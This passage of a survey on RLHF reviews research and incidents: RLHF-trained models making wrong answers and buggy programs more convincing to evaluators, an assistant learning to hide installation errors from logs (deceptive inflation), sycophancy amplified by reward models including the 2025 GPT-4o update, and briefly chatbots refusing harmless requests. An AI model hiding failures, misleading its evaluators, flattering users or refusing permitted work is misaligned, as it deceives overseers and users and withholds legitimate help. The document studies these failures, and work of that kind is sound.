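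For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and another trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with programming experience. The evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged 250 items per task from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

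| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval went up, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first column, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors did not come from less effort. The trained model's answers included made-up statistics that sounded authoritative, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. The person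 checking one of these programs rated it above the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, although it passed only 27% of the full tests and the untrained model's attempt passed 58%.

When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward instead, the model became more accurate and misled people much less. They concluded that the flawed reward had caused the problem, and that the problem had arisen from standard practice, without any attempt to make a model deceptive.

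The second conclusion has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They found that the software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being true. The descriptions of about a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

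A model in that position can only guess and then sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama whose context window fit the whole story, and a reward model that could also read all of it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again, the newer model learned almost nothing, but its accuracy didn't fall either, so the original result also depended on details such as the choice of model.

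Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real evaluators don't have time to read long documents. That is true of some labelling work, but the 2024 paper did not mention the cuts, and a company that found them in its own system would fix them. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They cited a tight academic budget, as each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days.

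The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title. The human study is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the source of the reward can't check them. It isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF usually does this. When the reward model had the information it needed, training on people's general preferences made the model more truthful.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

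An assistant that browses websites or installs programs does most of its work out of sight, and the user judges the result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam and Berkeley worked out what RLHF teaches when the person judging lacks information about what the assistant did.

In their main example, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log is silent, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose a success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the job 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. (These numbers are invented, but the structure is theirs.)

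| What the assistant does | True average | How it looks to a trusting evaluator | How it looks to a suspicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The trusting evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a failure occurred when the log is silent, and so values silence at −0.6. RLHF then teaches the assistant to hide errors. With the suspicious evaluator, who puts the chance at 90% and values silence at −5.4, RLHF produces an honest assistant.

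An evaluator who is too suspicious can also do harm. In a second example, the log is normally empty when a task succeeds, but the assistant can instead print a long report that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that an empty log hides a failure, the assistant learns to print the report every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next week's.

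They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they proved that one or the other must occur whenever partial information leads RLHF to the wrong policy. The core of the argument is short. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

RLHF selects the policy that looks best to human evaluators. If that policy is actually worse than the best one, people must overestimate it more than they do the best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification. Neither requires an intention to deceive, and the result also applies to DPO.

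The obvious remedy is to have the reward model account for what evaluators can't see, which is possible if the developer knows what they believe when they see a silent log. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF went wrong, this correction produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to distinguish a success with error-hiding switched on from one without it. Real developers don't know evaluators' beliefs this precisely, so showing evaluators more of what happened is more practical.

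### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

People can prefer flattering answers even when no information is hidden from them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. The 1,604 participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, even though these answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

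A slight preference for flattery is enough to cause trouble, and the exact solution of the RLHF objective shows why. This amplification is the subject of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper from February 2026. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 10% of the time, and labellers prefer agreement to correction in 52% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model the difference in score is log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. The best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by

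e^(0.08/β)

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is a factor of about 55, and the model would agree with the mistake 86% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it would agree 20% of the time. In practice, training stops short of the exact solution but moves toward it.

Real answers differ in many other ways, so the scores vary within each group. If p is the share of flattering answers, light optimisation changes it by approximately

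(1/β) × p(1 − p) × (average score of flattering answers − average score of the others)

Flattery therefore grows whenever flattering answers score higher on average, whether or not labellers enjoy it. If users are right 80% of the time, a reward model that can't check facts will do quite well by rewarding agreement, but it will also reward agreement when the user is wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

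The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it.

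This is the clearest case of human approval failing to track quality in a product, and it happened on a scale no university could have reproduced. It is weaker evidence against labellers, who judge other people's conversations for pay and have written instructions, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up is often the person being flattered. OpenAI's older reward signal had been better than the thumbs-up signal, but the company mistakenly trusted the trial over its testers' unease.

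### Where approval and quality agree

In many tasks people can see whether an answer is good, such as whether a recipe suits the ingredients in the fridge or an email has the right tone. RLHF also improved some things that labellers could check with effort. For example, it lowered InstructGPT's rate of invented facts on tasks with a supplied text. The repaired version of Wen's experiment also suggests that approval can track quality, since its reward model had learned from general votes rather than an answer key.

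Evaluators can also get help from AI. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection of long stories as Wen's team. Judges who couldn't read the story got 60% of the answers right on their own. After reading a debate between two language models, each defending one answer and quoting from the text, they got 88% right. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise programs, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, although it also reported some that didn't exist. Both results suggest that people with an AI assistant can judge work they couldn't judge alone. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this research tested the assistants on errors that training had not made persuasive.

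The assumption that labellers judge well enough therefore holds for tasks where they can see everything relevant and have the time and skill to check it. It is weakest for long documents, complex programs, work they cannot see, and conversations in which the person judging is also the one being praised. The first half of the assumption, that judging is easier than producing, is better supported, because the debate and bug-finding results depend on it. A developer can test whether people judge a particular task well enough by mixing questions with known answers into the comparisons and counting how many wrong answers they approve before and after training.

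## Are preferences the right target? Objections from philosophy and social science (from 2023)

If labellers saw everything relevant, made no mistakes and all agreed, a reward model could predict their choices perfectly, and training would produce the answers they prefer. Philosophers and social scientists have asked whether those would be the right answers. They doubt that a person's comparisons reveal a stable score, which is the first of the laboratories' five assumptions. Some also doubt that satisfying preferences should be the aim at all.

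Technical papers rarely discuss whether preferences are the right target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite InstructGPT or one of three related works by OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, so many of the papers would inevitably focus on preferences. The missing definitions are harder to excuse, because they had excluded papers that mention value alignment only in passing.

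### Where the idea of a reward came from

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, traced the ideas behind the reward model through economics, psychology and engineering. Their history starts in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook containing the advice to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey first quantified such ideas in an essay published in 1931.

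In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that lets economists write preferences as numbers. It concerns a person who chooses between gambles, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences don't jump when probabilities change slightly.
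- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one the person prefers.

If all four hold, every outcome x has a utility u(x), and the person prefers a gamble with probabilities p to one with probabilities q exactly when

Σ p(x) u(x) > Σ q(x) u(x)

The theorem measures how strongly people prefer an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. On a scale where the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, an outcome has a utility of 0.7 if someone finds it exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

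RLHF measures the strength of a preference by how consistently people choose. If labellers pick an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one 99% of the time, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If they pick a correct answer over one with a subtle factual error only 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4. The penalty for the spelling mistake is about eleven times as large, although few people would say it matters more.

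The term "reward" came from psychologists' experiments on animals, and the methods for maximising it came from control engineering, especially Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. An engineer minimising a machine's energy use has a definite goal. In RLHF, a model of people's choices replaces that goal, and those choices can change with the context or after a long labelling session.

Lambert and colleagues concluded that RLHF had inherited four assumptions: preferences exist, all of them can be measured, a higher reward means better behaviour, and an optimal solution exists. They also listed six "presumptions" that researchers act on but seldom defend. One is that the preferences in a reward model come only from the comparisons developers collect. This is doubtful, because a reward model starts out as a language model and may keep biases from its original training.

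The history shows where to look for faults in RLHF, but an idea from control engineering may still work for chatbots. RLHF doesn't need every preference to be measurable, only a ranking of possible answers. Its KL-penalised objective also has an exact optimal solution, which DPO uses. Experiments, beginning with OpenAI's over-optimisation curve, have contradicted the claim that a higher reward means better behaviour. Lambert and colleagues recommended testing reward models directly instead of judging them only by the chatbots trained with them. The Allen Institute, where Lambert worked, released RewardBench five months later.

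### What a preference leaves out

Four researchers from MIT, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge make the fullest philosophical argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*. The paper calls the usual approach "preferentist". This approach treats people as if they maximised a score, and counts an AI system as aligned if it satisfies their preferences.

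Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a comparison doesn't record. Suppose two labellers reject the same medical answer, one because the dose is wrong and the other because the tone is cold. Their choices look identical in the data, but the labellers may disagree about a new answer that gives the right dose in a cold tone. More comparisons can separate the two reasons, though only for the kinds of answer that labellers see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person judges the options by several values, weighs those values against one another where possible, and then chooses.

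People sometimes can't weigh their options against each other. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying at home with his mother. The student found neither option better, but they weren't equally good either, because a slightly more useful role in the war wouldn't have settled the matter. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Preferences between them violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

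A reward model cannot represent this. Suppose someone in the student's position, when forced to choose, picks fighting and staying equally often, even when the role in the war is slightly better. Between the two roles, the person picks the better one 90% of the time. Fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 0.58 to the better role, 0 to staying and −0.58 to the ordinary role, so it predicts that the person would choose the better role over staying 64% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of recommending the better role over staying by about three trillion. The chatbot would recommend fighting practically every time, even though the person had no preference between those two options.

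Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that offering a list of good options doesn't solve the problem of hard choices. One standard method keeps every option that no other option beats in all respects. That list can include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, because only the second provides cake, so the method can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. Wang grants that a language model can describe a choice as hard. Wang also acknowledges that a minority of philosophers think hard choices only reflect ignorance, in which case a complete ranking may exist even if nobody knows it.

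Economists have long argued that others can exploit people with incomplete preferences. Someone with no preference between staying at home and either role might swap the better role for staying at home, then swap that for the ordinary role, and end up worse off than at the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can avoid this by following a rule from recent decision theory and never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The rule blocks the second swap, so a rational person need not have a complete ranking. The researchers add that many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximise exactly, and that utility theory doesn't indicate which preferences are worth having.

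Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, take up a new way of life or get used to bad conditions, and an assistant that talks to them every day can influence what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this its main objection. If success means satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects its users scores no better than one that has changed what they want.

### An assistant's role

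Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the people an AI system affects should negotiate norms that suit its role, and that the system should follow those norms. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what the user values. It helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, allows the user's values to develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people.

The argument is strongest for an assistant that someone relies on for years, and for choices about careers, relationships or politics. It is weaker for single requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a score is reasonable for buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value against another. The point about rationality also matters less for InstructGPT, which treated each answer as a separate decision, than for an agent that pursues goals over many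 steps.

Somebody would have to write the norms, get people to agree to them and decide how they apply to new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want both democratic bodies with authority over AI systems and formal methods for reasoning about norms, but neither is ready for use on a commercial chatbot. Norms can also be incommensurable. An assistant's duty to respect a user's decision may conflict with its duty to prevent harm, and a job description doesn't always settle which comes first.

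Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to train assistants on people's judgements of what a good assistant would do. This is close to what RLHF already does. OpenAI asked its labellers how well an answer followed the instructions, not which answer they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that researchers have misdescribed their own method. Their proposal would therefore change the question labellers answer, and who chooses that question, more than it would change the training algorithm.

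### Helpful, harmless and honest

Anthropic already had a short list of norms from 2021, when Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because the words were "simple and memorable". In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues argued that these goals are vague and conflict with one another. The team, from universities in Sweden and the Netherlands, included computer scientists and a philosopher.

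The best-known conflict is between helping and avoiding harm. An overcautious chatbot might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. It might also refuse to tell a story about a transgender person, which can itself do harm by suggesting that the subject is improper. Helpfulness can also conflict with honesty. Saying "I'm sorry" makes a chatbot pleasant to use but may mislead people into thinking it has feelings. Sycophancy is another example, since agreeing with users can seem helpful without being honest.

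Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that Anthropic's method suggests a tolerance for harm, because it relies on judging which of two answers is less harmful. The moral complaint is weak, since choosing the lesser harm is often right, but there is a sound mathematical point behind it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so a pair of dangerous answers can produce the same data as a pair of safe ones. Developers can't tell from these comparisons that both answers are unacceptable unless they add a refusal to the options or collect a separate label.

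They are less convincing on honesty, where they argue that a language model can't express suitable uncertainty because it can't examine its own workings. An outsider can check whether a model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, whatever happens inside it. OpenAI also found that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence less reliable, which implies that the model had a better guide to its own accuracy before that training.

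Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues base their broader argument on system safety, the study of accidents in complex technology. The engineer Nancy Leveson used the phrase "curse of flexibility" for software that can do so much that nobody can specify what it should or shouldn't do. A general-purpose chatbot fits this description, and labellers who judge isolated answers can't foresee the harm those answers might do in a hospital or a school. The researchers recommend smaller models for limited purposes, along with institutions that give affected people a say. Limited models would be easier to check, but users could no longer rely on one assistant for every task.

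The criticism became milder between versions. The 2024 preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, calls value alignment "an impossible task" from a purely technical standpoint. The journal version calls it "misconceived" if people treat it as mostly technical, and allows that RLHF can be part of a wider design. The later claim is easier to defend, and few of the method's inventors would dispute it.

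### The people paid to choose

Labellers' working conditions affect whether their comparisons reflect their own preferences. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that labellers have an incentive to give the ratings they think a Western employer wants, whatever their own culture or opinions. Some underpaid workers may also have a chatbot make the comparisons, in which case the data contains chatbot output instead of human judgments.

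Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe low pay and insecure work in many countries. In October 2025 the news agency AFP reported that training AI generally pays just a few dollars. According to the version in The Star, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (2025), most workers can lose the job from one day to the next. CTV News, which ran the same report, quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an 800-member association of data labellers in Kenya. He outlined wounds in photographs of dead people and said that nobody provided mental health support. Some workers don't know who employs them. Brookings, an American research institute, cites an investigation in which Kenyan labellers for the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, which also supplied labellers for InstructGPT.

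SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, lists several labour disputes. In 2025 workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars said Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum wage. That September, media reported that people improving Google's Gemini models had complained about pay and conditions, and that the contractor GlobalLogic had then dismissed them. In January 2026 workers in Dublin at Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better wages.

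In the United States, workers have brought a class action against Surge AI, alleging that it denied them employee benefits by misclassifying them as independent contractors. The same law firm made similar allegations against Scale AI in 2024. Scale has since commissioned a study from the consultancy Oxford Economics to improve the standing of contract labelling (The National, *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'*, 2025). The allegations are not findings, and the study is weak evidence about Scale's workers because Scale paid for it.

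Much of this work isn't RLHF, because it involves tasks such as marking wounds or pedestrians in photographs rather than comparing a chatbot's answers. The GlobalLogic dispute is the closest of these cases to RLHF. Pay also varies. The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that Handshake AI, which recruits from a pool that includes more than 500,000 people with PhDs, earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training. Neither these reports nor companies' system cards give a typical wage for comparing answers. The evidence shows that exploitation is common in data work, but not how often it occurs in the comparison work behind a particular chatbot.

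### The case for comparisons

Defenders of RLHF can accept most of the philosophical objections, because a developer can use comparisons as evidence about values without equating the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues end by calling preferences proxies for values. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described reward modelling as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there was enough feedback. A labeller can compare two answers by what the law allows or what a good nurse would say, as well as by personal taste.

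Every alternative to preference comparisons also needs human input. People have to write demonstrations, draft principles, or check that an AI judge applies the principles properly, and they may be tired, biased or badly paid. Comparisons take relatively little effort, since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one.

Comparisons also produce numbers, such as a reward model's accuracy or a new chatbot's win rate against the old one. Bai and colleagues expected the most useful ideas to come from research on concrete AI systems. The critics have offered less to test. Neither Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nor Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trained an assistant using their own approach and showed that it served people better.

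This is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but an easily measured target can still be the wrong one, as the experiments on answer length showed. Researchers can also measure several of the critics' concerns by repeating comparisons weeks later, letting labellers mark two options as incomparable, or asking people whether they still endorse a choice after seeing its results. Liang and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2025 by simulating the consequences of an answer before asking evaluators for feedback.

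The assumption that a person's comparisons reveal a stable score is therefore approximately true only for a narrow task with clear instructions over a short time. Anthropic's reward models support it there, since they matched people's choices about helpfulness well. The assumption fails as an account of what a person values because it leaves out reasons, forces a ranking on hard choices and treats changing preferences as fixed. Nobody has yet measured how much worse these flaws make a chatbot's everyday answers.

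Some newer proposals still rely on people's judgements but give some judgements more weight than others. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that values and preferences form a hierarchy, but that ordinary training treats a deep moral commitment the same as a taste in style. It discusses letting users adjust a chatbot within limits set by a community. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard that people would endorse on reflection, such as accuracy instead of flattery. This standard would count against a sycophantic chatbot even if its users loved it. To apply it, developers would have to either ask people what they endorse on reflection or decide for them.

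### Written principles

Companies have partly moved from preferences to principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. An AI judge then compares pairs of answers. One of its instructions is to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024.

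Unlike a comparison, a written rule can state a reason. But Constitutional AI still turns comparisons into scores, so it has the same difficulty with hard choices. Its AI judge also has to interpret words as vague as "wise". Smart and colleagues fear that replacing human labellers with AI judges will leave people fewer ways to contest a model's values. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because of the company's claims about Constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated.

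There is no good evidence that academic criticism caused this change, and the dates rule out some obvious candidates. Constitutional AI appeared ten months before the history by Lambert and colleagues and twenty months before *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The Model Spec also came out before *Beyond Preferences*. Cost is a simpler explanation for the use of AI judges, which are ten times cheaper than people according to one estimate cited by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues. Older philosophical work may have had some influence. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that an AI agent should do what it morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. Influence in the other direction is easier to document, because *Beyond Preferences* cites Constitutional AI as an early step towards the kind of alignment it proposes.

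## Full courses and textbooks, and the shift to post-training (2023–2026)

In early 2023 a student could hear a single lecture on RLHF or read a few papers about it in a seminar. By that autumn Stanford had a whole course on learning from people's preferences, and by the summer of 2026 there were two textbooks. One starts with how people choose and comes to language models later, while the other starts with training a language model and treats preferences as one part of that process. Meanwhile developers had begun to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and lecturers increasingly called the whole subject "post-training".

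### Stanford's course on preferences

Daniel Brown was teaching preference learning before ChatGPT's release, in the University of Utah's autumn 2022 course *Human-AI Alignment*. Stanford University first offered CS329H, "Machine Learning from Human Preferences", a year later. According to its course description, each subfield had largely reinvented these methods independently, with few connections between subfields.

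The reading list began with a 1985 econometrics book by Kenneth Train that applies choice models to the demand for cars. The DPO paper, then about four months old, was optional. Later sessions covered marketing, cognitive biases, dueling bandits, robots and the ethics of crowdsourcing. Two guest lecturers spoke on mechanism design, which here means asking questions so that people gain by answering truthfully. Only one session, Nathan Lambert's guest lecture on RLHF on 29 November, had language models in its title. The 32-author critique from that July was on the reading list for the last lecture.

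In 2024 Stanford University widened the course description to cover "human and societal preferences and values". No title on that year's schedule mentions RLHF. The third week had a lecture on social choice, followed two days later by a guest lecture from Tan Zhi-Xuan, first author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

Students in the first course took turns writing up the sessions, commented on one another's notes and answered the comments, as in peer review. The notes from 2023 and 2024 became a book, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025). A central theme of its first chapter is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other options. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption when people choose among more than two options.

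The assumption can fail when users have different preferences. Suppose half of a chatbot's users always want a short answer and the other half always want a long one. Given one of each, they split evenly. Now add a second long answer that differs from the first by a few words. The short answer still wins half the time and the long ones get a quarter each, so the odds between the short answer and the original long one move from even to two to one. Under the assumption, those odds would stay even and each answer would win a third of the time. Each user individually satisfies the assumption, and it fails only because the group is mixed.

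Truong, Haupt and Koyejo put limits like this one in warning boxes next to the models. They ask instructors to teach them as core material, because "understanding when a model fails is as important as understanding when it works". They also draw connections that someone who studies only chatbots could easily miss. Elo chess ratings, for instance, come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model one game at a time. Another connection is to Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation teaches. For the difference between two scores, the information in one comparison is

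p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the first option wins. A pair that splits people evenly gives 0.25, while a pair on which 99% agree gives about 0.01. A developer who can afford only a few labels should therefore spend most of them on close calls.

By autumn 2026 the course had eighteen 80-minute sessions. Apart from an introduction and a summary, Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) divides them into five units:

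| Unit | Sessions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 3 | Choice models, including Bradley–Terry; neural reward models |
| Learning | 6 | Estimating preferences; choosing what to ask; RLHF and DPO; personalisation |
| Action | 3 | Assistance games; dueling bandits; recommender systems |
| Inversion | 2 | Reliability; correcting for style; people's limited rationality |
| Aggregation | 2 | Voting theory; fairness |

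The 19 October session covers RLHF and DPO, along with prompting, AI feedback and systems that combine several components. Two sessions and part of a third cover assistance games, in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the goal from the person's actions.

Students' work had also changed. The 2023 course relied on student-led presentations and discussions. In 2026 students also took three written quizzes and two oral exams, and an AI system interviewed them for 15 minutes in each of eight weeks. The subject now had enough settled content for multiple-choice quizzes.

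### A book about the training recipe

Lambert, who had spoken about RLHF at the 2023 ICML tutorial, started his own book in May 2024 and, according to its changelog, drafted the first chapters that August. Manning published the 312-page print edition in July 2026, and Lambert has kept revising the free version since. He explained why he wrote the book in *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. While training open models, he had looked for basic explanations of several common methods and found none. One was rejection sampling, in which a developer samples many answers from a model, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the original model on them.

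The two books cover some of the same mathematics, including the Bradley–Terry model and DPO, but differ in almost everything else:

| | Truong, Haupt and Koyejo | Lambert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | How people choose | How developers turn a text predictor into an assistant |
| Chapters | 7 | 17 |
| What readers need | Statistics, linear algebra and machine learning | Roughly a bachelor's degree in computer science |
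| Place of RLHF | One use of preference learning | One stage of post-training |
| Limitations | Warnings next to each model; chapters on voting and on whose preferences count | Chapters on over-optimisation, regularisation and evaluation |
| Source of the material | Lecture notes and several academic fields | Experience with open models and the research literature |

The 29 November 2026 version of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has about 45 pages on reinforcement-learning algorithms, six on the nature of preferences, and no chapter on voting or fairness. The Stanford book by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo has a chapter on each, but none on keeping a long training run stable or fitting it onto hundreds of processors. Lambert's book is more useful to a student who wants to train a model, and the Stanford book to one who wants to know what a reward model's score means or whose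 preferences it leaves out.

The authors also treat limitations differently. In the Stanford book, a limitation is usually a condition under which a model of choice no longer holds. Lambert is more concerned with what goes wrong during training and how to contain it. He calls over-optimisation inevitable when the target is as soft as a reward model's score, then describes tools that restrain it, such as the KL penalty. Both approaches are useful, but a penalty can't fix a score that loses a minority's preferences through averaging.

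Manning advertises Lambert's book as free of "irrelevant academic details", though its bibliography is more than twenty pages long. Lambert calls RLHF "an unusually academic field" whose published results are often noisy and hard to reproduce. He advises reading several papers on each topic before believing any of them.

### Courses in theory and alignment

Aadirupa Saha, who had helped organise the 2023 workshop on preferences, taught a course for mathematically minded students at the University of Illinois Chicago in autumn 2025. *RLHF Theory for AI-Alignment and Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) lists the Stanford book among its seven main texts and asks for familiarity with measure theory. After one class on alignment, it spends several weeks on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. A standard method, called UCB, picks the option with the highest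 value of

average reward so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the number of rounds played and n is how often the learner has tried that option. Say that after 55 rounds the learner has tried option A 50 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B five times, with an average of 0.5. Their values are about 1.00 and 1.77, so the learner tries B next. This is optimism about whatever is uncertain, while Zhu and colleagues recommended pessimism for RLHF. The advice differs because a bandit learner can still gather more data, whereas their policy had to make do with comparisons that somebody had already collected.

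Saha's students then moved on to dueling bandits and ordinary reinforcement learning, and reached PPO on 18 November. Each week they had to post a new unsolved problem. Little on the schedule is specific to chatbots, although the course description mentions a module on language models.

At the University of Washington, Natasha Jaques taught *Social Reinforcement Learning*, a course on how machines learn from and alongside people and other machines. In autumn 2025, the second week covered RLHF, including personalised versions, and the third covered verifiable rewards. The schedule lists robots that learn from preferences for week four and groups of agents for most of the remaining weeks. Another 55 students were trying to get in, and Jaques told those who didn't plan to read the papers to give up their places.

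Scott Niekum's courses at UMass Amherst show how the neighbouring subjects grew. *Human-Centric Machine Learning* (2024) had seven sessions on learning from preferences, including one on open challenges in RLHF. Its successor, *AI Alignment* (2026), had four sessions on learning from preferences. It still taught how to model human preferences and what guarantees RLHF can offer, but it also covered deception, attacks on models, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). The university scheduled it again for autumn 2026.

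Voting theorists also teach RLHF. In Edith Elkind's Northwestern University course, *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, PhD students present recent papers that apply social choice to RLHF and then try to extend them. Since different courses treat RLHF as statistics, reinforcement learning, a safety problem or a voting problem, a student might take two of them with little overlap.

### What an introductory class teaches

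Far more students meet the subject in a general course such as Stanford's CS224N. The plan for its 2026 lecture on post-training accounts for 75 minutes:

| Topic | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 15 |
| RLHF | 20 |
| InstructGPT and ChatGPT | 5 |
| Limitations of reinforcement learning and reward models | 5 |
| DPO | 25 |
| Human preference data, and human against AI feedback | 5 |

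DPO, which a university group developed, gets more time than the method it was meant to simplify. Yang also included several academic criticisms:

- Zheng and colleagues (2023) on how complicated PPO is in practice.
- Dubois and colleagues on simple methods that do about as well as PPO.
- Santurkar and colleagues on whose opinions the models' answers match, as a warning that labellers' biases can creep in.
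- Ryan and colleagues (2024) on the unintended effects of preference training. They had a reward model score the answer "I am from", followed by the names of different countries.

According to another slide, labels often come from low-wage workers overseas. The slides do not cite the 32-author critique, the voting theorists or the philosophers. Ten minutes is short for limitations and data together, but a survey of all of language processing has little room for more, and students can take CS329H for the rest.

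Parts of the lecture were out of date. One slide reads that open models "now almost all just use DPO", which was a fair description of 2024. Another still describes RLHF as "very underexplored", as Mu had in 2023. Only one slide introduces GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had become important by then because of a different kind of reward.

### Rewards that a program can check

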